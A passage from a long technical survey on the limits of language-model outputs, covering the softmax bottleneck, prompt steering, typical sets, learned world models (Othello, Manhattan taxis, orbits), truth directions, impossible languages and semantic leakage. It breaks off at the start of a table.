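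Meyer and colleagues draw this conclusion too, but elsewhere they state that no inference strategy can generate an inaccessible string, a much stronger claim than they prove. If a model gives one token a probability of 0.6 and another 0.4 at each of 20 steps, greedy decoding yields one string, while random sampling can yield any of about a million. The random numbers serve as extra input, and the number of prompts doesn't limit them. The proof doesn't cover beam search either, although Meyer and colleagues list it as an example. Beam search keeps several partial strings at each step and returns the most probable complete one, which may begin with a token that greedy decoding would reject.

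Limiting a text's probability to at most one half is a weak restriction, because nearly every long text that a model writes by sampling has a probability far below one half.

### Tokens that can never rank first

Another limit comes from the last step before softmax. The network's final layer produces a vector h of d numbers, and each token i in the vocabulary has a vector w of the same length. The token's logit is the dot product of the two:

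logit i = h1 × w1 + h2 × w2 + … + hd × wd

A model may have 50,000 tokens but only 1,000 or so numbers in h, so it can't set all the logits independently. *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (2017) described this limit using a table of the true log-probabilities of language, with a row for each context and a column for each token. The table's rank is the size of the largest set of rows in which no row can be made by adding up multiples of the others. If the rank exceeds d + 1, where d is the length of h, the model's distribution must differ from the true one in at least one context, however the model is trained.

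In the extreme case, a token can never be the most likely one. Take a model with d = 2 and four tokens:

| Token | Vector | Logit for h = (a, b) |
|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 0) | 3a |
| B | (0, 3) | 3b |
| C | (−3, −3) | −3a − 3b |
| D | (0, 0) | 0 |

The logits of A, B and C always add up to zero, so at least one of them is zero or more. D's logit is always zero, so D can at best tie with the others. This happens when h is (0, 0) and every token has a probability of 25%. Any other h gives D a lower probability. Geometrically, A, B and C are the corners of a triangle and D lies inside it. Whichever direction h points in, one of the corners lies further in that direction than D.

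Demeter, Kimmel and Downey (2020) proved in *Stolen Probability* that the same is true in any number of dimensions. A word whose vector lies inside the convex hull, the smallest convex shape that contains all the vectors, can never be more probable than every word on the hull. They trained small models with 50, 100 and 200 dimensions and looked up the highest probability each word reached anywhere in the training text. In the better of their two designs, the average for the 500 best-placed interior words was 0.4% with 50 dimensions and 40% with 200. For words not classified as interior, the average with 200 dimensions was 97%.

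The effect therefore shrinks as models grow, and it is almost absent from models that people use. In *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022) used an exact method to check 7 language models and 143 translation models. They found tokens that could never rank first in 13 of the translation models and in none of the language models. They did not expect these rare, noisy tokens to affect translation quality.

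More recent work explains why the bottleneck affects likely tokens so little. Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Lost in Backpropagation*, prove that two dimensions are enough for a model to give the top token its correct probability to any desired precision, for a vocabulary of any size. For example, if all the token vectors lie on a circle, each extends furthest in its own direction. Any token can therefore rank first when h points in that direction, and a longer h pushes its probability closer to one. Basri and Jacobs (2026), in *The Softmax Bottleneck Does Not Limit the Probabilities of the Most Likely Tokens*, extend the result from the top token to the top m tokens. Even if the token vectors are random, a model can give accurate probabilities to a fairly large number of top tokens. The bottleneck mostly distorts the probabilities of unlikely tokens.

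A model may also fail to learn a distribution that it can represent. Training computes how each of the tens of thousands of logits should change, then passes this information back to the rest of the network through only the d numbers of h. In several families of models, including GPT-2 and Llama 3, Godey and Artzi found that this step loses 95% to 99% of the signal, measured by its size.

They demonstrated the consequences with an artificial language in which every text repeats a single symbol. A transformer with 576 dimensions can in principle represent this language perfectly, and it learned to do so when the vocabulary was small. With 131,072 symbols, no learning rate they tried worked properly, although each symbol appeared about 300 times on average in the training data. The experiment shows that an output can be in the support and representable by the architecture, yet never become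 likely. This is not a fixed barrier, since larger models trained on ordinary text learn repetition without trouble.

### Steering a model with prompts

The limits described so far hold for every prompt, but *What's the Magic Word?* tested how much short prompts can achieve. For passages from Wikipedia, an automatic search looked for up to 10 tokens that, placed before the passage, would make a chosen token the most likely continuation. Across three models with between 7 and 40 billion parameters, the search succeeded at least 97% of the time when the target was the token that really came next in the passage. It succeeded at least 85% of the time when the target was among the model's 75 most likely tokens. It even made some of the *least* likely tokens the most likely with four prompt tokens or fewer.

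These figures are lower bounds, because the search may have missed prompts that work. They are also compatible with the counting argument, since there are 50,000^10 prompts of 10 tokens and only 50,000 possible next tokens. If the targets were 20 tokens long, there would be far more of them than prompts. The last result also shows that an output's low probability after one prompt is a poor guide to whether another prompt can elicit it.

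Controlling the full next-token distribution with a prompt is harder than controlling its top token. Wang, Zhu and Shi (2025), in *Distribution Prompting*, constructed target distributions and searched for prompts that would make a model reproduce them. The easiest targets to match put almost all the probability on one token or spread it almost evenly over the whole vocabulary. Targets in between were the hardest, even with soft prompts. Networks with random weights showed the same pattern, so training can't be its cause. Distributions produced by language models were easier to match than random ones.

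People usually want something less exact than a particular token or distribution, such as a reply of a certain length or a formal tone. *GenCtrl* measures whether requests in a dialogue can achieve this. If a property has N possible values, and one wants to find all those that occur with a probability of at least p, the number of samples needed for a confidence of 1 − δ is the larger of N and

ln(δ/N) / ln(1 − p)

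With 10 possible lengths and both p and δ set to 5%, the method requires 104 samples. It ignores values less likely than p, so it identifies the likely outcomes rather than all the possible ones.

The team found that language models were rarely controllable on simple tasks, though results varied considerably between models and tasks. The high success rates in *What's the Magic Word?* are compatible with this finding because the two studies test different things. *What's the Magic Word?* searches a great many token sequences for any that works on a given passage. The team's study draws requests from a fixed range and counts a value as controllable only if it can be reached from most starting points. A chatbot user's situation is more like the team's setup, so a prompt that produces some output is of little use if the user has no way of finding it.

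Agarwal, Angell and colleagues (2026) separate these two obstacles mathematically in *BOReFT*. They steer a frozen model by changing its internal activity in a small number of learned directions, and score the outputs with a program. The shortfall from the best possible score is the sum of a representational gap and a search gap. The representational gap is the difference between the best possible score and the best average score that any setting of the steering directions achieves, so more searching cannot reduce it. The search gap is the rest of the shortfall, which remains because the search has not found the best setting. When a model fails to produce a desired answer, an observer usually sees only the total shortfall.

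### Typical texts

A further limit applies to long texts that a model writes by random sampling. In *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers*, Mudireddy, Bell and Mudumbai (2025) compare a text's log-perplexity with the average entropy of the distributions from which the model drew the tokens. Log-perplexity is the average, over all the text's tokens, of minus the base-2 logarithm of the token's probability. A distribution's entropy, measured in bits, is the average of minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability over random draws from that distribution. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit.

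They prove that the two averages almost certainly get very close as the text gets longer. At each step, the drawn token may be more or less probable than the entropy implies, but the expected difference is zero whatever came before. Over thousands of tokens these differences largely cancel out, just as the proportion of heads in many coin tosses settles near one half. The texts for which the two averages are nearly equal form the typical set, and a long text drawn from the model almost certainly belongs to it.

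To see how small this set is, imagine a model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and an entropy of 1 bit per token. A typical text of 1,000 tokens has a probability of about 2^-1000. Together, the typical texts have a probability of almost one, so there are about 2^1000 of them. There are 50,000^1000, or about 2^15,610, possible strings of that length. The typical texts therefore make up about one in 2^14,610 of the strings to which softmax gives a nonzero probability.

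That is a tiny fraction, but 2^1000 is about 10^301. A service that wrote a trillion such texts every month would need at least 10^289 months to go through them all, so nobody will run out of typical texts. We also can't infer from the set's relative smallness whether it contains a particular good idea.

Mudireddy and colleagues also make the stronger claim that the typical set is a vanishing fraction of grammatical strings. This requires the further assumption that the model's entropy per token stays at least some fixed amount below that of a uniform choice among all grammatical strings. If grammatical strings had 5 bits per token, for example, there would be 2^5000 of them at this length, and the typical ones would make up one in 2^4000. The assumption is plausible for any useful model, but it is just as plausible for a human writer, because nobody chooses uniformly among grammatical sentences,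 most of which are nonsense like "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously". The result therefore cannot show that language models are unusually confined.

The most probable text is not necessarily a typical one. For example, if a model has only two tokens and repeats the previous token with a probability of 0.9, its most probable text of 1,000 tokens is a single token repeated 1,000 times. Greedy decoding produces this text, but the probability of getting it by sampling is 0.9^1000, or about 2 × 10^-46. Each text with around 100 switches between tokens is much less probable still, but there are so many of them that sampling practically always produces one.

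Something similar happens with books that a model has memorised. Llama 3.1 8B gave the correct tokens in an excerpt from *Alice in Wonderland* an average probability of about 99%. Mudireddy and colleagues call the excerpt over-typical because it is even more probable than expected from the model's entropy. Greedy decoding would reproduce the excerpt if each correct token were the most probable one. Random sampling at 99% per token would reproduce 1,000 tokens exactly only about once in 23,000 attempts.

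For texts that Llama and GPT-2 had written themselves, the log-perplexity stayed close to the entropy, as the theorem predicts. An article from *Harper's Magazine* fell well outside Llama's typical set, with a log-perplexity several standard deviations above the entropy. So did a text written by ChatGPT, which shows that one model can produce a text that another would almost never produce. The typical set depends on the model, the prompt and the temperature, so a text that is atypical under one set of conditions can be typical under another.

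### What the limits depend on

None of these calculations depends on what the strings mean. Suppose a valid proof of 1,000 tokens is copied with one "is" changed to "isn't", making the argument invalid. If both words are single tokens, the two texts have the same length, and the counting bound and the packing bound are the same for both. The short contradiction "The shop is open and the shop is not open" is much easier to elicit than a long random string, which breaks no rule of logic because it asserts nothing. A string is harder to reach when it is longer and when the model can predict less of it without help from the prompt. How hard a single token is to reach depends on the position of its vector among the others.

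The bounds also count strings, and many strings can express the same idea. If an argument has 10^20 phrasings and only one in a billion is accessible, 10^11 accessible phrasings remain, and any of them would express the argument. A text too long to obtain with one prompt may be obtainable in ten parts with ten prompts. To keep an idea out of reach, these limits would have to exclude all of its phrasings, including the short ones and those a reader could assemble from pieces.

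A model could satisfy every bound in this section and still assign a higher probability to the faulty proof than to the valid one. Which proof is more probable depends on the vector h that the network computes at the position where they differ, and therefore on what it has learned about the text so far.

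## The argument that learned representations constrain outputs

If what a model has learned determines its logits, logic and meaning may constrain its outputs after all. The argument for this runs as follows:

1. Text has regularities that come from grammar, from the meanings of words and from the world people write about.
2. A model can reach a low loss on text it has not seen only by representing these regularities.
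3. The network computes the next-token distribution from its representations.
4. So the model's outputs follow the regularities.

Hardly anyone disputes the first premise. The third is trivially true if "representations" means all the activity in the network. The argument needs the more specific claim that the patterns carrying information about, say, whether a shop is open are also the ones that raise and lower the relevant logits.

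Learned representations can constrain outputs weakly or strongly. A representation that lowers a contradictory token's logit by 1 makes that token about 2.7 times rarer relative to a consistent alternative, while one that lowers it by 13.8 makes it about a million times rarer.

### Text as a kind of physics

The pseudonymous writer janus gave an influential version of this argument in the essay *Simulators* (2022), which compares a trained model to the laws of physics. The laws determine how any arrangement of matter develops from one moment to the next, and the model determines how any text is likely to develop from one token to the next. According to janus, training pushes a model to infer the "semantic physics" behind its training text, much as physicists infer physical laws from observed events.

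The essay separates the simulator, which is the rule, from the simulacra, which are the characters and processes that unfold according to it. A student's failure in an exam reflects the student's grasp of the material, not a fault in the laws of physics. Likewise, a good model continuing a dialogue between a logician and a fool should write sound arguments for the logician and bad ones for the fool. On this view, a model is bound by the regularities of text, including the ways people lie, blunder and make things up. Its output will follow logic only where the text it is continuing does. This is weaker than the claim that language models are logical, but it is still a constraint, because fools in stories make typical mistakes rather than random ones.

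Laws of physics apply even to arrangements of matter that have never occurred, and janus similarly expects a model to be able to continue situations that its training text never described. But janus also notes that if the training text covers only some situations, several different "laws" may predict it equally well and give different predictions for all other situations. Much of the experimental work on the argument examines which of these laws a model learns.

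### What a low loss requires

In any given context, the expected loss is the sum of two quantities:

expected loss = H(P) + KL(P ‖ M)

Here P is the true next-token distribution, M is the model's, and H(P) is the entropy of P, which no model can reduce. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far M is from P. It is never negative and is zero only when M and P are identical. A model with the lowest possible loss therefore gives every token its true probability in every context. If two contexts have different true distributions, its last layer must produce a different vector h for each, because the same h would give the same probabilities.

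For a perfect predictor, then, the second premise is nearly a theorem. But it covers only distinctions that affect the next token, and real training stops well short of perfect prediction. If a distinction matters at one position in a million, and representing it would lower the loss there by 1, the average loss would fall by only 0.000001. So a model could fail to learn a rule that seldom matters and still have almost the same average loss.

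*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives an extreme example. Two players drop discs into a grid with seven columns and 1,000 rows until it is full, and the only rule is that nobody may choose a full column. A model that always gives each column a probability of 1/7 has no information about the grid, yet it predicts a legal move in more than 99% of positions. If the players choose at random among the open columns, its loss is also close to the lowest possible, because 1/7 is the correct probability until a column fills up. Predicting single tokens well is therefore weak evidence that a model represents the process that produced them.

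### A board inside a game model

The classic evidence that prediction can nevertheless produce such representations comes from the board game Othello. Players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour, so whether a move is legal depends on the current colours of the other discs.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer called Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each move was one token naming a square, so the training data included no board or rules. After training, the model's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. At that rate, it would make an illegal move in about one of every 170 60-move games.

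Memorisation can't explain the low rate of illegal moves. There are four possible opening moves, and the team trained another model without any of the games that begin with one of them. In those games, the model still made illegal moves only 0.02% of the time.

The team then trained probes, which are small separate networks that predict a property from the main network's activity. At the best layer, the probes were wrong about whether a square was black, white or empty only 1.7% of the time. For a network with random weights, the error was about 26%.

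A successful probe establishes that the information is there, but not that the network uses it. To test this, Li and colleagues paused the network partway through its computation and changed its activity until the probe reported a slightly different board, for example with the disc on square E6 black instead of white. Each step of the change followed the formula

new x = x − α × (gradient of the probe's loss for the altered board)

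where x is the network's activity and α is the step size. They repeated this at each of the following layers and let the network finish. If the altered board had N legal moves, they compared these with the model's top N predictions and counted the mismatches in both directions. The model's original predictions had 2.68 errors on average when scored against the altered board, and the predictions after the edit had 0.12.

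The edit worked just as well on boards that no legal game can reach, where the errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The training data contained no games that passed through such positions, so the model must have been computing legal moves from the altered board rather than recalling what usually came next.

Simple linear probes had failed, with error rates above 20%, which suggested that the network encoded the board in a complicated way. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) reports a simpler explanation. The network records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent, so black discs switch categories every turn. With these labels, linear probes work, and adding a vector to the network's activity is enough to change its predictions. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, also found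 the board layout in seven language models trained on the game, with accuracies of up to 99%.

Othello-GPT is close to a best case for the argument. The rules are exact, the training games never break them, and the board matters for nearly every token. Few regularities in ordinary text meet all three conditions.

### A map that the outputs do not always follow

In a harder test, Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan. Each example gave the origin and destination, followed by directions such as "north, east, east". They trained one model on shortest routes and another on random wanderings. Both predicted legal turns almost 100% of the time.

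The team proposed a stricter standard, under which a model recovers a set of rules if it gives nonzero probability to exactly the sequences the rules allow. No softmax model can meet this standard, so in practice they counted a turn as accepted if the model gave it a probability above 1%, which tests how much probability the turn gets rather than whether it gets any.

They then compared pairs of routes that led to the same intersection and had the same destination. A model that represents its position properly should accept the same continuations after both. On this test, scored from 0 to 1, the random-wandering model got 0.50 and the shortest-route model 0.10. The map they reconstructed from the random-wandering model's routes had streets with physically impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist.

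The weakness showed when journeys included detours. When each turn had a 1% chance of being replaced by another legal turn, the share of valid journeys from the shortest-route model fell from 99% to 69%. At a 10% chance, it fell to 8%. The random-wandering model did much better, with 97% of its journeys still valid when each turn had a 50% chance of being replaced.

The team found something similar with logic puzzles about seating. GPT-4 solved every puzzle in which the clues fixed all three seats. But when two different lists of clues left the same seating arrangements open, it often gave different answers about which further clues would be consistent with each list, and it scored 0.21 on the test of this. GPT-4 is far behind today's models, but its results illustrate how a system can reach correct conclusions without treating logically equivalent premises alike.

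Vafa and colleagues concluded from the taxi results that their models were very far from recovering the street map. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) found the map inside the random-wandering model. For 99.6% of intersections, they could read the taxi's location from the network's activity with at least 90% accuracy. They also edited that activity to "teleport" the taxi to another intersection one move from its destination. In 93% of 200 test scenes, the model then chose the correct move for the new location. It chose that move in 8% of scenes after an edit towards a random intersection, and never without an edit.

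The illegal moves instead come from overlap between the network's representations of intersections. The network represents more than 4,500 intersections with vectors of 1,600 numbers, and most of the variation among these vectors lies in only 244 dimensions. The vectors therefore overlap, so activating one partly activates others, which is called superposition. Late in a long journey that is still far from its goal, the signal for the correct intersection weakens. Another intersection's vector can then become the most active and promote a move that is legal there but not at the taxi's real location.

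Such journeys were rare in training but common in the test. Training journeys started 9 moves from their goal, whereas the median distance in the test was 32. Even so, only 8.5% of the test journeys contained an illegal move. When Beckmann and colleagues kept strengthening the signal for the correct location, that share fell to 2.7%.

They also found that intersections with the same legal moves tend to have similar vectors. Confusing two of them often does no immediate harm, because a move that is legal at one is legal at the other. A similar arrangement in a language model would make mix-ups between words used in similar ways less likely to produce nonsense, though nobody has established this from the taxi model.

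These results support the second premise for the random-wandering model, since training on next turns produced a faithful map. They also weaken the step from premises to conclusion, because a network can represent the streets correctly, use that representation, and still output an illegal turn. The original verdict largely holds for the shortest-route model. Beckmann and colleagues could reliably read off only 12.7% of its intersections, although it had learned the direction to the destination fairly well. On a shortest route to a known destination, direction alone is enough to predict many turns, so representing individual streets helps this model less than it helps the random-wandering model.

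### Orbits without Newton's law

A model may also predict a process by representing a different regularity from the one an observer has in mind. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer on simulated planetary orbits, with each planet's coordinates turned into tokens. It predicted positions almost perfectly, even for solar systems it had not seen. The team then trained it further to predict the force on each planet. According to Newton, this is

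F = G × m1 × m2 / r²

where m1 and m2 are the masses of the two bodies, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. To find out what law the model's predictions implied, the team used a program that searches for a formula fitting a set of numbers. For one sample of solar systems, it returned a force proportional to cos(cos(2.19 × m1)), which doesn't even depend on distance. Each of the five samples yielded a different formula, and none was Newton's. When the team gave a comparison model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same procedure recovered the correct law every time.

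The result is good evidence that a model can predict accurately without the representations a physicist would want, but weaker evidence that the model represented nothing systematic. A planet's mass affects the force on it but hardly affects its path, because a heavier planet also needs more force to accelerate. A model trained only on paths would therefore gain little accuracy from representing the planet's mass.

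*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced part of the failure to tokenisation. The original model divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave each bin a random vector at the start of training, so the vectors for neighbouring positions were initially unrelated. Training only partly corrected this, and without a good representation of position, the network could not calculate distances accurately.

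In a simplified version of the task, Liu and colleagues trained their transformer to read and predict coordinates as ordinary numbers, adding noise to make it more robust. What it learned depended on how many earlier positions it received. With 100, linear probes could read the dimensions of the planet's elliptical orbit almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998, where 1 is perfect) but the force less well (about 0.9). With only the last two, the probes could read the force almost perfectly (0.999) but the ellipse's dimensions less well.

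The long-context model had learned something like Kepler's description of orbits as ellipses, and the short-context model something like Newton's mechanics. Both describe these orbits correctly. The Keplerian model predicted better because fitting a curve to many points is less sensitive to noise. Training to reduce the loss favours any representation that predicts well, and tokenisation and context length affect which one a model learns.

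Othello is another case where a model represents only as much as prediction requires. When Vafa and colleagues trained Othello models further to output the whole board, the boards often contained errors but still allowed exactly the same next moves as the true board. This makes sense for a transformer, which has access to all the earlier moves again on its next turn and so doesn't have to keep track of a distinction before it matters.

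### Improbable, impossible and inconceivable events

Games and orbits have exact rules, but semantic rules are harder to state. One way to study them is to compare descriptions of events that are strange to different degrees. Levitating a feather with one's mind is impossible, but people can imagine it. Levitating a feather with the number five is inconceivable, because a number isn't something anyone could use as a tool. The second description breaks a semantic rule, whereas the first only conflicts with how the world works.

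In *Shades of Zero* (2025), people easily told impossible events from inconceivable ones, but rated both as having practically no chance of happening. The experimenters then tested whether the probabilities that language models gave to the descriptions separated the categories, with ungrammatical endings such as "chilling a drink using at" as a baseline. The models' probabilities predicted people's likelihood ratings, and also separated impossible from inconceivable descriptions, which those ratings did not.

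This is an example of the soft constraint that the argument predicts, since descriptions that break a semantic rule tend to get lower probability. The result concerns categories as a whole. In individual cases, a strong association between words can make a description that breaks the rule more probable than one that follows it.

A sentence's probability mixes several influences together, but the network's internal activity may keep them apart. *Is This Just Fantasy?* (2025) uses a simple method to look for such distinctions, which is to subtract the average activity for one category of sentence from the average for another:

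v = mean activity (improbable sentences) − mean activity (impossible sentences)

The dot product of v with the activity for a new sentence indicates which category the sentence resembles more. The researchers built three such vectors, for the steps from probable to improbable, from improbable to impossible, and from impossible to inconceivable.

Positions along the probable–improbable vector correlated strongly with how likely people thought an event was, and much less with their other ratings. Positions along the impossible–inconceivable vector correlated with how easily people could picture the event and with whether the sentence mentioned physical objects and places. So the networks do not seem to represent inconceivable events merely as extremely unlikely ones. But these correlations alone do not establish that the networks use the vectors to choose the next token, which the third premise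 requires.

### Directions for truth

Edits like those in the Othello experiments provide better evidence on the third premise, and researchers have made similar edits to representations of truth. In a 2024 paper, Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark took the average activity of a LLaMA-2 model for true statements, subtracted the average for false ones, and used the difference as a "truth direction". They added it to the model's activity for false statements, subtracted it for true ones, and measured how the model's probabilities for the labels "TRUE" and "FALSE" changed.

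*MURANO* (2026), which presents software for such experiments, repeated the test. Adding the direction to false statements closed 88% of the gap between the model's scores for true and false statements. Subtracting it from true statements closed 98%. The original figures were 85% and 97%, so the result replicates well. It is evidence that the network uses this direction when asked to label a statement, but the network may not use it in the same way when writing its own statements.

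Negation makes matters more complicated. As *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) recounts, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler found that probes trained on affirmative statements fail on negated ones, because the network represents truth in two dimensions. In simplified form, their model is

activity ≈ average + t × g + t × p × q

where t is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The vector g is a general truth direction, and q is a direction whose sign depends on whether the statement contains a negation.

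Among affirmative statements, true and false ones differ along g + q, so that is the direction a probe learns. Among negated statements they differ along g − q. If g and q are at right angles, the probe's response to this difference is proportional to

(g + q) · (g − q) = |g|² − |q|²

If the two vectors are equally long, this is zero, and the probe can't separate true negated statements from false ones. If q is longer, the probe gets them backwards and classifies "Paris is not in Italy" as false. A probe that looks like a truth detector may therefore fail on "not", the word that matters most for contradictions. The network itself does better than the probe, because g still separates true statements from false ones in both groups.

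*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) distinguishes directions that track truthfulness in one domain from a direction that tracks it across domains. Editing a model along most of the domain-specific directions made its behaviour slightly more truthful, but editing it along the general direction made it less truthful. Editing it along the domain-specific direction for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) reduced truthfulness even more. The researchers conclude that a general direction may be good enough for monitoring a model, but that changing its behaviour reliably seems to require domain-specific ones.

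If that is right, models seem to have several partly separate representations of truth rather than a single one that governs everything they write. These representations would constrain some kinds of output more than others.

### Languages that no community speaks

These constraints could all come from the training text, or some could come from the transformer itself. Linguists have debated a version of this question using "impossible" languages, which have rules that no human language seems to have, such as placing a word by counting positions. In a 2023 *New York Times* essay, Noam Chomsky, Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull claimed that programs like ChatGPT can learn possible and impossible languages equally easily.

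Julie Kallini and colleagues tested the claim in *Mission: Impossible Language Models* (2024) by training small GPT-2 models from scratch on ordinary English and on systematically altered versions of it. In some versions, they shuffled the words of each sentence. In another, they put the marker for a singular or plural verb four words after the verb. The models learned ordinary English most efficiently. The shuffled versions were the hardest to learn, and the version with the moved marker was only a little harder than English.

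Some of this difference would arise with any learner. Shuffling n different words at random can add up to log2(n!) bits of unpredictability to a sentence, or about 22 bits for ten words, and no learner could remove them. But if every ten-word sentence is reordered in the same way, anyone who knows the rule can undo it, so the language is exactly as predictable in total as English. Such languages were still harder for the models to learn, which must be due to how the models learn. A likely reason is that they pick up relationships between nearby words more easily than relationships between scattered ones.

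Later studies found a weaker preference. In *Anything Goes?* (2025), Xiulin Yang and colleagues trained GPT-2 models on 12 languages. The models could mostly distinguish a real language from its altered versions, but they did not cleanly separate all the real languages from all the impossible ones. *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (2025), by Imry Ziv and colleagues, tested more languages and more kinds of alteration, and found that GPT-2 usually learned a language and its impossible counterpart equally easily.

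Chomsky and his co-authors were therefore wrong about some impossible languages and roughly right about many others. The transformer does favour certain patterns, but too weakly to account for the rules that trained models follow, so most of the constraint must come from the text. This is no problem for the representation argument, because its first premise is about text. But it means that a small model trained on text with a strange rule will often learn that rule. There is no evidence here that a transformer would favour logic if its training text did not.

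### Whether the constraint needs meaning

Some critics object that none of this structure amounts to meaning. The best-known version of this argument is Emily Bender and Alexander Koller's *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). It defines meaning as the relation between a linguistic expression and what a speaker intends to communicate with it, which usually concerns something outside language. Bender and Koller argue that a system trained only on text cannot learn this relation, because its training data contains the expressions but not the things they are about.

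They illustrate this with an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two islands. The octopus knows nothing of life on land, but it becomes so good at predicting the islanders' messages that it can impersonate one of them. Then the other islander writes that a bear is attacking and she has only some sticks, and asks for advice. The octopus has never encountered a bear or a stick, so it can't help.

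A related objection draws on Wittgenstein's distinction in the *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) between following a rule and behaving in accordance with it. Planets behave in accordance with Kepler's laws but don't follow them, and a planet that departed from its ellipse would not have made a mistake. Someone could similarly argue that a language model that never calls a bachelor married behaves in accordance with a rule about the word "bachelor" without following it.

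The representation argument can hold even if both objections are correct about meaning, because it concerns which strings a model is likely to produce. To constrain those strings, an internal pattern only has to vary with the relevant facts and affect the logits. Othello-GPT was trained only on move sequences, so it is debatable whether its internal activity *means* that square E6 is black. But changing that activity changes the predicted moves in the way the rules of Othello require.

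Some accounts of representation are less demanding than Bender and Koller's account of meaning. Beckmann and colleagues apply two conditions from the philosophical literature. The structure inside the network must correspond to the structure of its subject, and the network must use this correspondence. They argue that the taxi model meets both conditions.

If two states of the world would lead people to write exactly the same text, a model trained only on that text cannot learn to tell them apart, so its outputs can't depend on which one is real. For example, if everyone wrote that a certain mushroom was safe, whether or not it was, a model trained on their writing would probably say so too, however well it represented the regularities of the text.

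Bender and Koller also used the octopus to predict what text-trained systems would fail to do. In an appendix, they gave GPT-2 the plea about the bear and the sticks, and it produced useless replies. Current models give sensible advice, but unlike the octopus, they were trained on a great deal of text about bears and sticks. Their success therefore does not refute the claim that a system can't give useful advice about things its training text never covered.

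## Cases where association overrides logic or meaning

According to the representation argument, a model's outputs follow the regularities of its training text. Many of these regularities are only associations between words or facts that tend to occur together. Associations help to predict text even when the things they link have no connection in logic or meaning, so training can build them into a model's representations alongside the rules of Othello or the map of Manhattan. When an association and a rule favour different outputs, the model may follow the association. Its representations still limit what it is likely to write, but these limits differ from those of logic or meaning.

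### Yellow and school buses

GPT-4o continued the prompt "He likes yellow. He works as a" with "school bus driver". Gonen, Blevins and colleagues (2024), in *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?*, call this semantic leakage, meaning that a word in the prompt influences the answer more than its relevance justifies. They wrote 109 prompts of this kind and paired each with a control prompt that left out the irrelevant word, such as "He works as a". A separate program then determined which of the two answers was closer in meaning to the irrelevant word. The Leak-Rate is the percentage of pairs in which the answer to the full prompt was closer, with ties counting as half. A model without leakage would score about 50%.

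All 13 models scored above 60% on each of three measures of similarity, and GPT-4o scored between 70% and 85%. To interpret these figures, suppose that a share s of the answers moves towards the irrelevant word and the rest fall either way at random:

Leak-Rate = s + (1 − s)/2

GPT-4o's scores then correspond to a share of 41% to 70%. In the Llama models, leakage was greatest under greedy decoding, so random sampling does not explain it. The associated answer often ranks first.

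Some of the prompts contained idioms. In one, a woman got cold feet when it was her turn to speak, and she stayed at home the next day because she had hurt her... GPT-4o completed this with "ankle". The literal meaning of "feet" influenced the answer, although the idiom has nothing to do with feet.

*Guilt by Association* (Chen, West and Gonen, 2026) also tested prompts in which the detail belongs to somebody else, such as "Henry likes koalas. Michael's favorite food is". All nine models tested still leaked, and four leaked more than when both sentences were about the same person. This rules out one defence of the school bus driver, that writers usually mention details for a reason and the model was building a coherent character from the one it had. Another possible explanation is that passages of text tend to stay on one subject. If a sentence about koalas does make eucalyptus more likely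 in the next sentence, whoever is eating, leakage could help a model predict text even though it is a bad way to infer what Michael eats.

The same mechanism produces stereotypes. When the prompt said someone had walked past a place or activity associated with women, such as a cosmetics store, the share of answers describing that person as female rose from 14% to 35%. Chen and colleagues also measured the odds of "she" against "he" as the next word in four models that had only been pretrained. Merely walking past the store multiplied the odds in the stereotyped direction by about 1.9, almost as much as shopping there, which multiplied them by about 2.2.

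Evidence on whether larger models leak less is mixed. *Am I Blue or Is My Hobby Counting Teardrops?* (2025) found that, on one set of prompts, the Leak-Rate of Llama base models fell from 83% to 69% as model size increased. Gonen and colleagues found no such decline in the models they tested.

### Facts learned together

Associations can also come from the training data rather than the prompt. In *Generalization or Hallucination?*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned five open models, training them further on a small set of statements about invented people. For some people, the data contained two facts, for example that Alice lives in Paris and that she speaks French. For others, it contained only the first, for example that Raul lives in Paris. The models then predicted that Raul speaks French. This is called out-of-context reasoning because the premises are in the training data,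 not in the prompt.

The team repeated the experiment with unrelated facts. Given that Alice lives in France and writes programs in Java, and that Raul also lives in France, the models tended to predict that Raul writes programs in Java.

Each experiment used five pairs of facts. In the training data, a fifth of the people had both facts and the rest had only one. The team tested each model on the missing facts by ranking ten candidate answers by the probability the model gave them, with the most likely at rank 0. Five of the ten were of the wrong kind, such as cities when the question was about a language. A model that had learned only which kind of answer to give would therefore place the expected answer at rank 2 on average. The table gives the average rank for the best, middle and worst of the five models.

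| Pairing | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| City and its real language | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| Sport and music | 0.17 | 0.56 | 1.28 |
| Country and programming language | 0.15 | 0.77 | 3.63 |
| Profession and colour | 0.82 | 1.15 | 1.84 |
| City and a wrong language | 0.19 | 1.33 | 4.55 |

The models made the sensible inference almost perfectly. They also made most of the baseless inferences better than a rank of 2 would suggest, though the effect for professions and colours was weak in some models. Inferring the wrong language was harder, presumably because the models already associated Paris with French.

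Huang and colleagues trace both kinds of inference to the way training chooses among solutions that fit the data equally well. They studied a one-layer transformer in which two matrices, called the value and output matrices, together turn a person's name into an answer. When training adjusts the two matrices separately, it favours a product with a small nuclear norm, which is the sum of the matrix's singular values and tends to be small when its rows resemble each other. A simplified version of the problem has one unknown, x:

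| | Lives in France | Writes Java |
|---|---|---|
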